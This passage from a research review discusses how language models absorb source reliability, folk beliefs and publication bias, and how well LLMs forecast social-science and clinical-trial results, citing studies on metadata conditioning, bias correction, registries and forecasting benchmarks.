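A model that learns to trust a source might also absorb that source's errors. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried tags that were partly reliable. The model treated the two tags alike when each was right half the time, and the difference in treatment grew as the tags became more informative. When the good tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed its rare wrong definitions more than the rare right definitions with the bad tag, even though the questions and answers in its training text contradicted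 the wrong definitions and supported the right ones. If the result carries over from random tags to real writers, a model could absorb a health columnist's wrong claim about one remedy because the columnist is right about 19 others.

Folk beliefs also differ from ordinary mistakes in being consistent. People misremember a date in many different ways, but thousands of them make the same claim about knuckles. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how much this matters when nothing in the text identifies the writer. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was:

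share = probability of the correct solution ÷ (probability of the correct solution + total probability of all the wrong solutions that the error-making program could have written)

A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights scored 59%, a modest preference for the correct solution. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, it scored 49%, so it had no preference. The pattern was the same in models with up to 3 billion weights, which scored 55–57% with random errors and 49–51% with a consistent rule.

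When the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, the model tended to prefer whichever kind of solution was more common. It preferred the wrong solution in 72% of comparisons when wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones three to two, and in 90% when the ratio was four to one. Krestnikov also changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo" in a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, and found no preference for the originals either.

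The models did favour the correct version in one case, where a false rule spoiled only the first multiplication in a solution. Krestnikov could not establish why. Krestnikov also withdrew an earlier explanation, that models prefer truth because it is easier to compress, after it failed further tests. The paper makes no claims about commercial models.

Nothing in these problems let the models identify a source. The untruthful writers in Joshi and colleagues' experiment were also fairly consistent, but the model could separate them from the truthful ones because each equation carried its writer's name. Consistent errors are hard to filter out of anonymous text, but when writers can be identified, consistency may make a mistaken group easier to recognise. People who share a folk belief often have little else in common, which makes them harder to recognise as a group.

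### Labelling the training text

Developers could make sources easier to recognise by labelling each training document. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tried this with biographies of invented people. One eighth of their training text consisted of useful biographies, whose facts each appeared 100 times during training. The rest was junk, biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared no more than once. With the junk included, the model stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without it. That rose to half when the researchers put a special marker at the start of every useful biography, without any explanation of what it meant.

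However, the junk was useless only because its facts came up too rarely to learn, not because they were false. Junk that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did no harm. The model had learned which documents contain recurring claims, not which are accurate. A website that promotes the same useless remedy on every page would also contain recurring claims.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models on real web pages. For the first 90% of pretraining, they put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for the same model trained without addresses. Training without addresses took 50% more text to reach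 56.7%. The score on TruthfulQA rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but the researchers trained each model only once, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

Users could also steer the model by putting a site's address before a question. It answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. So the model had learned differences between the two sites' pages that affect its answers, although the trivia site's address may have helped only because its pages look like a quiz.

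Gao and colleagues then replaced each site's address with a fixed random string, and the model did just as well on the ten tests. So the model benefited in training from knowing which documents came from the same site, and did not need to recognise the name "Wikipedia". They suggest that the model may have learned to prioritise useful sites, as the argument about reliability predicts, or may have organised its knowledge better without learning anything about the sites' quality. Their experiments do not show which explanation is right. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) questions whether such labels help in every setting.

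### Sources named in the prompt

A model that had learned which sources to trust should also be able to choose between them when they conflict in its prompt. Researchers have tested this on models newer than Pythia and GPT-3, with mixed results. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting information from different sources and found that they clearly preferred sources with more credible reputations, even when they could decline to answer. But the preferences the models stated when asked differed considerably from the ones they showed in their choices.

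By contrast, *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy, found that recent models did poorly at what it calls a relatively straightforward task. It suggests that this is because a model rarely sees several documents on the same subject side by side in training, so it gets little practice in comparing them. That explanation also bears on the by-product argument. The paper predicts that capable models trained with source labels would do better. The two findings are compatible, since a model can favour the more credible source on average and still accept too much from the less credible one.

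Models seem to judge a source less well from a bare statistic than from a familiar name. The models in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* leaned towards a source's answer even when the prompt said its accuracy was 0%. A well-known newspaper's name appears in many training documents alongside people's reactions to its reporting, whereas the model has to work out for itself what a percentage in a prompt implies.

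A model that weights sources by how well they agree with the rest of the text may overestimate the reliability of popular sources, because other writers repeat what those sources say.

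## The case that reading alone cannot correct some distortions

A collection of published papers can mislead even if every paper in it is accurate, because some studies were never published. Knowing which journals to trust does not help a reader find those studies. Statisticians treat this as an identification problem. Data identify a quantity if only one value of it could have produced them. If two different worlds would leave the same record, no reader, however able, can tell from the record which one is real.

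### Two worlds, one record

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true. Their tests detect a true effect 80% of the time (80% power) and have a false-positive rate of 5%. The true hypotheses give 160 positive results and 40 nulls, and the false ones give 40 positives and 760 nulls. That makes 200 positives and 800 nulls, a success rate of 20%. If journals publish every positive result and one null in ten, the published record contains 200 positives and 80 nulls, a success rate of 71%.

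A reader who knows that journals published one in ten null results can multiply the 80 published nulls by ten to recover the total. Without that rate, the reader can't rule out that researchers ran only 280 tests and journals published them all. In that case, with the same power and false-positive rate, 248 of the 280 hypotheses would have to be true.

| | Filtered world | Unfiltered world |
|---|---|---|
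| Tests run | 1,000 | 280 |
| True hypotheses | 200 | 248 |
| Published positives | 200 | 200 |
| Published nulls | 80 | 80 |
| Share of published positives that are false | 20% | under 1% |
| Share of published nulls that missed a real effect | 5% | 62% |

In the filtered world, 40 of the 200 positives are false whether journals publish all the nulls or none of them. But a reader needs the missing nulls to work out that share. Ioannidis (2005) explains in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* that a positive finding's chance of being true depends partly on the ratio of true to false hypotheses in the field. That ratio is one to four in the filtered world and nearly eight to one in the unfiltered one. A reader who mistakes the filtered world for the unfiltered one will expect one or two false positives among the 200 instead of 40.

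If two worlds have different success rates but produce the same published record, the record has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them. By Bayes' theorem, reading it leaves the reader's odds unchanged. A language model trained only on that record, whatever its size, would give the same success rate in both worlds, because identical text and training settings produce an identical model. Its answer would be wrong in at least one of them. Other text could help, such as an editor's account of how many null results the journal rejects.

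Reading more papers from the same journals may even mislead readers who ignore publication bias, as *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* found. In its simulations of tests that missed 40% of true effects, a false claim was likely to become accepted unless null results were at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim did not always help. False claims were much less likely to be accepted when journals became more willing to publish null results as a claim gained acceptance, which may happen in practice because results that contradict a popular claim are newsworthy.

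### Why published effects are too large

Filtering also distorts effect sizes. An effect size is how much an action changes an outcome, often stated in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the outcome varies between people. A study's estimate differs from the true effect by chance, and its standard error is the typical size of that difference. Suppose the standard error is 0.1 SD and journals publish only estimates more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, a common cut-off for statistical significance. An estimate then has to exceed 0.196. If the true effect is 0.2, about half of all studies pass, and their average is too high because the studies with low estimates are missing:

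published average = true effect + standard error × φ(c) ÷ (1 − Φ(c)), where c = 1.96 − (true effect ÷ standard error)

Here φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c, and 1 − Φ(c) is the area under the curve to the right of c, which is also the share of studies that pass.

| True effect (SD) | Share of studies that pass | Average published effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 0.25 |
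| 0.2 | 52% | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 85% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | nearly all | 0.50 |

A useless remedy and one with a real effect of 0.2 therefore look much alike in print, while a remedy with an effect of 0.5 is reported accurately. In *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, the economists Andrews and Kasy (2017) use this pattern to advise readers in fields where journals favour significant results. Readers can accept an estimate as reported if it is close to zero or more than about four standard errors away, but they should reduce one that is around two standard errors away. A person or a model could apply this advice to a single paper if they knew roughly how strongly the field's journals favour significant results.

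### Traces of the filter

The reply to the identification argument is that real papers report more than whether a test succeeded. If the true effect were 0.28 and journals published everything, about one estimate in five would fall below 0.196. A large collection of estimates with none below that line has plainly been filtered. *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2019) shows how to measure the filtering from evidence like this.

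Their first method uses replications, in which researchers repeat published studies with new participants. Suppose someone repeats all 280 published tests from the worked example. In the filtered world, about 70 of the 200 positives would come out null the second time, and about 7 of the 80 nulls would come out positive. In the unfiltered world, both numbers would be about 41, because a pair of identical tests is as likely to give a positive and then a null as the reverse. The ratio of 70 to 7 therefore means that journals in the filtered world are ten times as likely to publish a positive result as a null. Researchers can use the replications to tell the two worlds apart, which they could not do from the original record alone.

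The method compares the two kinds of reversal because the replication rate alone is a poor guide. Andrews and Kasy point out that if most true effects were small, many results would fail to replicate even if journals published everything. The method requires that replications measure the same effect as the original and that the publication decision not depend on the replication's result. The second condition fails if journals print only replications that debunk a famous result.

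The other method needs only the original papers. If the true effect is 0.2 and journals print only significant positive results, published studies with a standard error of 0.05 will report an average effect of 0.20, those with a standard error of 0.1 will average 0.28, and those with 0.2 will average 0.50. Without this filter, less precise studies would scatter more widely around the same average. The method attributes any departure from that pattern to the filter. It assumes that the true effect is unrelated to a study's precision, which Andrews and Kasy call a strong assumption. That assumption would fail if, for example, small trials gave patients more intensive treatment than large ones and really did help them more.

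Two methods of estimating publication bias, one using replications and the other using only the original papers, gave similar results for 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals, all of which another team had repeated. The replications implied that an insignificant result was 2.9% as likely to be published as a significant one, and the original papers alone implied 3.8%. After correction for this bias, the 95% confidence intervals of 12 of the 18 results included zero, up from two before.

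The two methods agree, which is evidence that the filtering of published papers can be estimated from the papers themselves. But the estimates are imprecise, and the 2.9% figure has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. The replication team had chosen the most important significant finding in each paper, so the figure reflects both the journals' preference for significant results and the team's. The two methods also gave broadly similar estimates in a larger sample of 73 psychology studies.

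There were no replications of research on minimum wages, so Andrews and Kasy relied on 1,000 estimates from 37 studies. They found that insignificant results were about 30% as likely to appear as significant findings of job losses. Correcting for this cut the average estimated fall in employment, for a 1% rise in the minimum wage, from 0.041% to 0.018%. Their results varied on whether significant findings of job gains were also less likely to appear. The chance of these appearing, relative to significant findings of job losses, was 0.70 in the main analysis, 0.23 when the economists assumed that the true effects followed a bell curve, and 1.17 with a method that assumed no particular shape. The same estimates therefore led to quite different conclusions about which results go missing, depending on what the analyst assumed about the true effects, which nobody can observe directly.

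Even when the assumptions hold, both methods recover only relative chances of publication. If journals published half of all positive results and one in twenty null results, 2,000 tests would produce the same published record as the 1,000 in the worked example. A reader could still work out that 20% of tests succeed, but not how many studies went unpublished. The corrections also don't fix mistakes within the studies. If people who take vitamins are healthier to begin with, and every study overlooks this, correcting for publication bias gives a better estimate of how much healthier they are, but not of how much the vitamins contribute.

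### When the traces are faint or misleading

Researchers also change their results to get past the filter. This is called p-hacking, after the p-value, which must fall below a threshold for a result to count as significant. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) models two forms of it. In fast p-hacking, a researcher discards a failed experiment and runs it again. In slow p-hacking, the researcher makes small changes, such as dropping an outlier, until the result is just significant. Fast p-hacking always makes the published average less accurate. Slow p-hacking makes it less accurate when journals filter weakly but more accurate when they filter strongly.

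In the example with a true effect of 0.1, the filter alone produces a published average of 0.25. If researchers push every estimate between 0.15 and 0.196 to just above 0.196, the average falls to about 0.225, because the altered results are smaller than most of those that passed without manipulation. This average is closer to the true effect, although almost half of the published results have been manipulated.

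A reader who attributes the whole distortion to journals would therefore apply the wrong correction. Cai and colleagues can separate selective publication from p-hacking, but only by assuming a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. They estimate that p-hacking removed as much as 54% of the bias from selective publication in research on behavioural nudges, and added 27% in research on whether aid promotes economic growth. They describe these results as suggestive.

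Small literatures pose another difficulty, because a handful of studies leaves too few traces to measure. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models*, explain that different models of the filter then give different corrections and that the data seldom show which model is right. One alternative is to calculate the worst case. If every study estimates the same effect with the same standard error, and a share p of studies reaches print, a formula that John Copas and Dan Jackson published in 2004 reduces to:

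largest possible bias = standard error × φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) ÷ p

The published average overstates the true effect most when journals print only the highest estimates. With a standard error of 0.1 and a published average of 0.28, the true effect could be as low as 0.26 if 90% of studies were published, 0.20 if 50% were, and 0.10 if 10% were.

The formula thus requires a guess about a single number instead of a detailed guess about the filter. *Nonparametric worst-case bounds for publication bias* (2024) notes that this number is unknown in practice, so analysts try a range of values. The original formula also assumes that more precise studies are at least as likely to be published as less precise ones. Hu and colleagues found that this assumption can fail when publication depends on statistical significance, and they developed bounds for a wider class of filters.

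### Records made before the results

A trial registry, a public list on which researchers enter a trial before anyone knows the outcome, can supply the missing number. In the worked example, a registry of all the tests would have 1,000 entries, and a reader who found only 280 of them in journals could rule out the unfiltered world. If the registry also held the results, the reader could count the successes. Andrews and Kasy make the same distinction, and note that an analyst who has the unpublished results can measure the filter under weaker assumptions.

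Registries can also improve a summary of the published trials. Hu and colleagues describe a method that uses registries to estimate each study's chance of publication, then weights the study by the inverse of that chance. A null result with a one-in-ten chance of being published would count ten times, which is what the informed reader did with the 80 nulls. According to *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, registered clinical trials provide the best available evidence on unpublished results, and the paper's one-in-ten figure for antidepressants comes from them.

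Lee proposes using registries to find out whether models have inherited the bias. For several areas of medicine, a researcher would compare the success rate in journals with the rate in the registry, and test how well models forecast trial results in each area. If models err more where journals are more selective, that would be evidence that the journals cause the errors. Lee has not run this test. It would have to allow for other differences between areas, since trials in some may be harder to predict.

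With registered reports, journals decide whether to publish a study based on the plan that researchers submit, and they agree to publish it whatever the result. This also removes authors' reason to abandon a paper when the result is null.

In the psychology comparison that Lee cites, 44% of registered reports and 96% of standard papers had positive results, which are odds of 0.79 to 1 and 24 to 1. If both groups tested similar hypotheses in similar ways, a positive result was about 30 times as likely as a null result to become a standard paper. Andrews and Kasy found a similar ratio for economics. But researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, and p-hacking probably accounts for some of the positive results in standard papers, so the preference for publishing positive results may be weaker than this ratio suggests.

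These records cover only a small part of what people try. Hardly anyone registers a home remedy before taking it, so a model reading about one has no list of attempts to compare with the testimonials. Chauhan wants scientific institutions to index null results. That would extend the record within science but would not cover home remedies.

### Training on failures

Even if the missing failures were available, a model would still have to learn from them. Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) tested this in chemistry in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*. They started with a language model trained to predict reaction products on about 396,000 examples from US patents, which mostly record successes. They trained it further on a narrow class of reactions in which a halogen atom, such as bromine, attaches to a ring of carbon atoms. The model had to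 predict where on the ring the atom would attach.

The researchers used ordinary fine-tuning to train one version of the model on successful reactions alone. For the other, they trained a classifier to distinguish successful reactions from 748 failed ones. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase its score, to reward predictions that the classifier labelled successful. They did this once with 220 successful reactions and once with 22. The table shows how often each version predicted the right product for reactions it had not seen.

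| Successful reactions in training | Fine-tuned on successes only | Reinforcement learning with failures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

With 22 successes, fine-tuning did not improve the model, but the version trained with failures gained almost four percentage points. With 220 successes, ordinary fine-tuning did better. Failures helped here when successes were scarce, but 198 more successes helped considerably more than the 748 failures. The two versions differed in training method as well as data, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the failures. Results also varied with the choice of training examples, and both versions did poorly on one of the five random splits.

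Toniato and colleagues generated all 748 of those failures by moving the halogen in the correct product to the wrong place, rather than by running experiments. This works only when someone already knows the right answer, so it can't replace the results that chemists never published. A reader in the filtered world could not recreate the 720 missing nulls this way without knowing which hypotheses had failed.

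A second test used real experiments in which chemists had systematically varied the ingredients and conditions. A reaction counted as a failure if its yield of the intended product was 1% or less. When successes were scarce, training with failures raised accuracy from 61.0% to 64.4% on the examples used to tune the model. On the final test, where a prediction counted as correct if the right product was among the model's first ten guesses, accuracy rose only from 42.7% to 44.1%. With all the successes included, the version trained with failures was still more accurate, at 89.1% compared with 87.7%, unlike in the halogen test.

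How much we can learn from a failure also depends on why it happened. Lee separates flawed studies from sound ones that found no effect, and adds a third group for cases where nobody can tell. In the worked example, 5% of null results missed a real effect. If the tests had 30% power instead of 80%, that share would be about 16%, and a model that took every null result as proof of no effect would draw more false conclusions.

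Chemists still seldom publish failed reactions, according to *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field. The review recommends electronic laboratory notebooks, which would store failures in the same format as successes. It also suggests that models could pick out reactions likely to fail, and automated equipment would then run them to fill the gaps in the data.

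## Missing null results and what models predict about experiments

Measuring what a literature leaves out requires a list of studies compiled before their results were known. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits used such a list in *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014). It came from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. The programme records every experiment, published or not. Franco and colleagues traced 221 of them and found that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. Most of the loss happened before submission, because researchers never wrote up roughly two thirds of their null results.

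A rejected paper is often still available as a manuscript on someone's website, where a language model can learn from it, but an experiment that nobody wrote up leaves at most a data file.

Drug trials allow a fuller comparison, because a company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States must submit its trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whatever the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with what journals had published.

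| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published, matching the FDA's judgement | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The journals published 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 51% of trials were positive. The drugs' average benefit over a placebo was 0.41 SD in the journals and 0.31 SD in the files, so the drugs did work, but the journals overstated their benefit by about a third. The 11 trials published as if they were positive would mislead even a reader who knew how many trials were missing from the journals.

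Researchers can also get a positive result by choosing an easy comparison. Lee cites a review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations about fluids. In 93% of them, the researchers claimed to beat traditional methods, but 79% of those claims relied on comparisons with weak versions of those methods.

*An excess of positive results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 standard psychology papers and 71 registered reports. Results were positive in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports. With only 71 registered reports, sampling error could put the second figure between about 32% and 55%, still far below 96%.

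In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) estimated how many null results there should have been in political science, because they had no list of attempted studies. They used GPT-5 mini to classify 101,475 articles published since 2010. Of the 39,820 that used statistics, 94% reported a significant result in the abstract and 18% reported a null result, but 1.7% reported only null results. That share was higher for preregistered studies, in which researchers publicly record their plan before they start, but still only 6.3%.

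To work out what share to expect, Briggs and colleagues assumed that three quarters of the hypotheses political scientists test are true. They took from earlier research an estimate that the field's tests detect a true effect only 25% of the time. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the chance that a test gives a null result is:

1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80

If a study has five independent main tests, each with an 80% chance of being null, all five will be null 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Out of 1,000 such studies, about 670 will have at least one significant result and 330 will have none. Null-only abstracts are so rare that, even if all 670 are published, only about 12 of the other 330 can be published with a null result in the abstract. A study with at least one significant result is then about 26 times as likely as a study with none to be published with a finding in its abstract.

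That ratio depends on the assumptions, and Briggs and colleagues estimate that significant results are favored by a factor of between ten and a hundred. Unpublished studies explain only part of this preference. Some of the 330 research teams may have tried further analyses until one was significant, and others may have published their null results but left them out of the abstract. Whole articles will therefore give a model more null results than abstracts alone.

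### Simulated respondents

A model that learned from this record without correcting for the missing results would predict that most experiments succeed and would overestimate their effects. Researchers can test this with experiments whose results were not in the model's training data. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In a typical survey experiment, researchers show people different messages and compare their answers to the same question. The team had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans might after seeing each message, and used the difference between the average answers as the predicted effect.

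In that working paper, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation was again strong, and the predictions were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies not yet published or posted online when GPT-4's training data ended, so the accuracy did not come only from memorized results. In a second collection, of 606 effects from 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. However, the predicted effects were systematically too large.

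Correlation does not detect when a model overestimates every effect by the same factor. Suppose three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is perfect, although every prediction is double the true effect. A campaign could still use the model to choose the best message. But a researcher who used it to plan an experiment would recruit only a quarter of the people needed, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. The experiment would then probably miss a real effect and produce another unpublished null result.

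The overestimates may come from the published literature. Selective publication inflates reported effect sizes, so a model that learned from journals how large effects usually are would overestimate effects in new experiments too. Testing models on unpublished studies rules out that they memorized the results, but they could still have learned this general bias.

Exaggerated effects may also come from asking a model to play the participants. Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* reports that simulated subjects often give answers that are biased, sycophantic or less varied than people's. Participants in a real survey may skim the message or have made up their minds long ago, whereas for the model the message may be the only part of the prompt that changes between groups. Less varied answers would exaggerate an effect further if researchers state it in standard deviations. A 2-point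 shift is 0.1 SD if the standard deviation is 20 points, but 0.2 SD if it is 10.

There is good evidence that the method matters. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) uses an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 climate interventions or none. Given a profile of each participant, three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) predicted that person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and action on the climate. On a 100-point scale, the predictions missed the real answers by 24 to 26 points on average. Two regressions fitted to human answers did only slightly better, at 23 to 24 points.

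The models did much worse at predicting the effects of the interventions. Their estimates were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. The regressions had the advantage of learning from human data, but the comparison still shows that realistic answers do not guarantee accurate effects. A simulated population can be nearly right in each group and still get the difference between groups badly wrong, while one that is 20 points too high in every group will get the difference right.

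Li and Ji then changed only the prompt. Adding examples of answers from similar people made the simulated answers more realistic, but it made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude's error on climate action rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. In a different prompt, they asked the models to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their sense of obligation. This reduced the errors in eight of the nine combinations and lowered each model's average error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points. The models' training didn't change between prompts, so the literature they learned from can't account for these differences.

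The models made errors partly because they linked attitudes too closely to behaviour. Belief in climate change correlated with taking action at only 0.11 among the human participants, but at 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers and 0.75 with the step-by-step prompt. A model that predicts a message will change people's minds may therefore also predict that it will change what they do. Telling the model that behaviour changes less than attitudes reduced its error for one intervention, made almost no difference for a second and increased it for a third, where the model had already underestimated the effect.

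Li and Ji mostly measured how far off the estimates were, not whether they were too high, so their experiment shows that simulation can distort effects, but not how much it contributed to GPT-4's overestimates. To separate the two causes, researchers could give one model the same set of experiments twice, once asking it to simulate the participants and once asking it for the result.

### Forecasts from a study's plan

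Asking a model directly for the result can also work. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested this on one large study of emotions and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

Some tests of this kind inherit publication bias. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a GPT model on 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments. The model had to pick out each conclusion from two false versions, one with the direction reversed and one that typically denied any relationship. It was right 78% of the time. But all the experiments came from papers in leading economics journals. If 95% of the true conclusions reported an effect, a model that assumed every experiment found one and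 guessed its direction at random would score 47.5%, compared with 33% for guessing among all three options.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. This avoided both simulating participants and relying on results selected by journals. The results first became public in 2026, and Vivalt tested each model only on papers released after its training data ended. The models had no internet access. After checks that each question matched a reported result, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained.

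GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, was eligible for 862 of these questions, from 21 papers released since May. Its median error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for guessing the average effect from the other papers. The table compares the forecasts on the same 21 papers by mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Zero every time | 0.040 |
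| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

A model that predicted a large success for every experiment would not beat a forecast of zero by this much. The newer models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly well calibrated. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result 75% to 83% of the time. For GPT-5.1, the oldest, it did so 65% of the time.

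To see whether large forecasts were too large, Vivalt fitted a straight line:

average result = constant + slope × forecast

A slope of 1 would mean that when one forecast is 0.1 SD higher than another, the result is also 0.1 SD higher on average. The slopes were 0.86 for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5. If the constant is zero, a slope of 0.86 means that a forecast of 0.20 SD goes with an average result of 0.172 SD, so the forecast is about 16% too high. That is modest compared with the 40% overstatement from repeating the published average in a field where selection had raised it from 0.20 to 0.28 SD.

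Random errors in the forecasts would produce a slope below 1 even if the literature were unbiased, because the highest forecasts tend to have the largest upward errors. If errors unrelated to the truth made up 14% of the variation in Astra's forecasts, that alone would give a slope of 0.86. When Vivalt ran the same requests again, Astra's two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.987, so randomness between runs explains only about one of those 14 percentage points. The rest could be mistakes the model makes consistently about particular studies, or a general tendency to exaggerate.

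The slope also misses optimism that is equally large in every forecast. If a model added 0.1 SD to each one, the slope would still be 1, and the error would show up in the constant. A few unusual papers could also move the slope noticeably, because there are only 21 papers and many supply dozens of questions.

### Studies that never report

Most of Vivalt's papers were too new to have been through selection by journals. But their authors had already written them up and released them, and in Franco and colleagues' data most null results disappeared at that stage.

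Suppose researchers register 100 experiments, of which 40 have an effect of 0.20 SD and 60 have none. They release all 40 successes and ten of the null results. The average effect is 0.16 SD in the 50 released studies but 0.08 SD in all 100. A model that forecast 0.16 every time would appear unbiased when tested on the released studies, but its forecasts would be twice the true average for all 100. If the model had learned from earlier studies filtered in the same way, it would do well on the test because its forecasts shared the released studies' bias.

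Results can also go missing within a paper. Claude Opus 5 wrote 14,103 questions from the registered plans, but Vivalt could match only 5,307 of them to a result. Differences in wording and format probably explain many of the mismatches. Some of the unmatched questions may concern outcomes that researchers planned to measure but left out of the paper, and the forecasts for those never received a score. Vivalt acknowledges that selection could affect the findings, and suggests that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast. Correcting for this selection would require results from the registered studies that never reported any.

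### Which outcome the question names

Models may also give tilted answers for reasons unrelated to research papers. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as a person taking an exam. They asked each model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100%. Their score is:

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

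Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive skew as optimism and a negative skew as pessimism. Fourteen models had positive skews of 4 to 17 points. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had negative skews of 5 and 8 points.

The formula does not support that interpretation, because it is the same as P(success) + P(failure) − 100. A positive skew means the model gives too high a probability to whichever outcome the question names. A model that gives success 70% and failure 40% has a skew of +10, and so does one that gives success 40% and failure 70%. A model that gives success 90% and failure 10% in every scenario, even hopeless ones, has a skew of zero. Cho and Koshiyama also split the score into separate parts for success and failure, and those parts, unlike the headline figures, could reveal a preference for good outcomes.

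This tendency still matters for research forecasts, because researchers usually ask how likely a study is to succeed. A model that overestimates the probability of whatever outcome the question names would look as if it had learned the literature's bias toward positive results. Researchers could check for this by asking in half of their questions how likely the study is to fail.

Fine-tuning strongly affects the skew. Cho and Koshiyama compared chat models with their base versions, which had only been pretrained. In all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family, the chat model had the lower skew, by 6 to 16 points. In all four pairs from Meta's Llama family, it had the higher skew, by 15 to 41 points, although some of the Llama base models often failed to give a usable number. Both models in a pair had learned from the same pretraining text, so a biased literature can't explain the difference.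 When a scenario stated the true rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, every model repeated it and the skew disappeared.

### The clinical-trial test

Lee's proposed test would show whether models overestimate a clinical trial's chance of success when given only what was known at the start. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already run a similar test in *Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?* They asked several models to predict whether trials had succeeded, and compared them with HINT, a system specialised for this task.

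| Model | Successful trials it identified | Failed trials it identified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3 | 96.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 15.0% |
| HINT | 57.7% | 47.3% |

The language models called nearly every trial a success, as Lee would predict. HINT did not have this bias, but it was hardly better at telling successes from failures. Its two percentages average 52.5% and GPT-4o's average 53.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The GPT-3.5 result is based on more than 2,100 trials, but the GPT-4o result is based on only about 43. Jin and colleagues also give two different figures for the share of failures GPT-4o identified. All of these models are now old.

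The models predicted only success or failure, so their answers do not show how confident they were. A forecaster who believed that every trial had a 55% chance of succeeding would predict success for all of them, yet be only slightly too optimistic. For comparison, *DeepImagine* (2026) reports that 50.45% of 14,451 phase 2 and phase 3 drug trials with posted results missed their main objectives.

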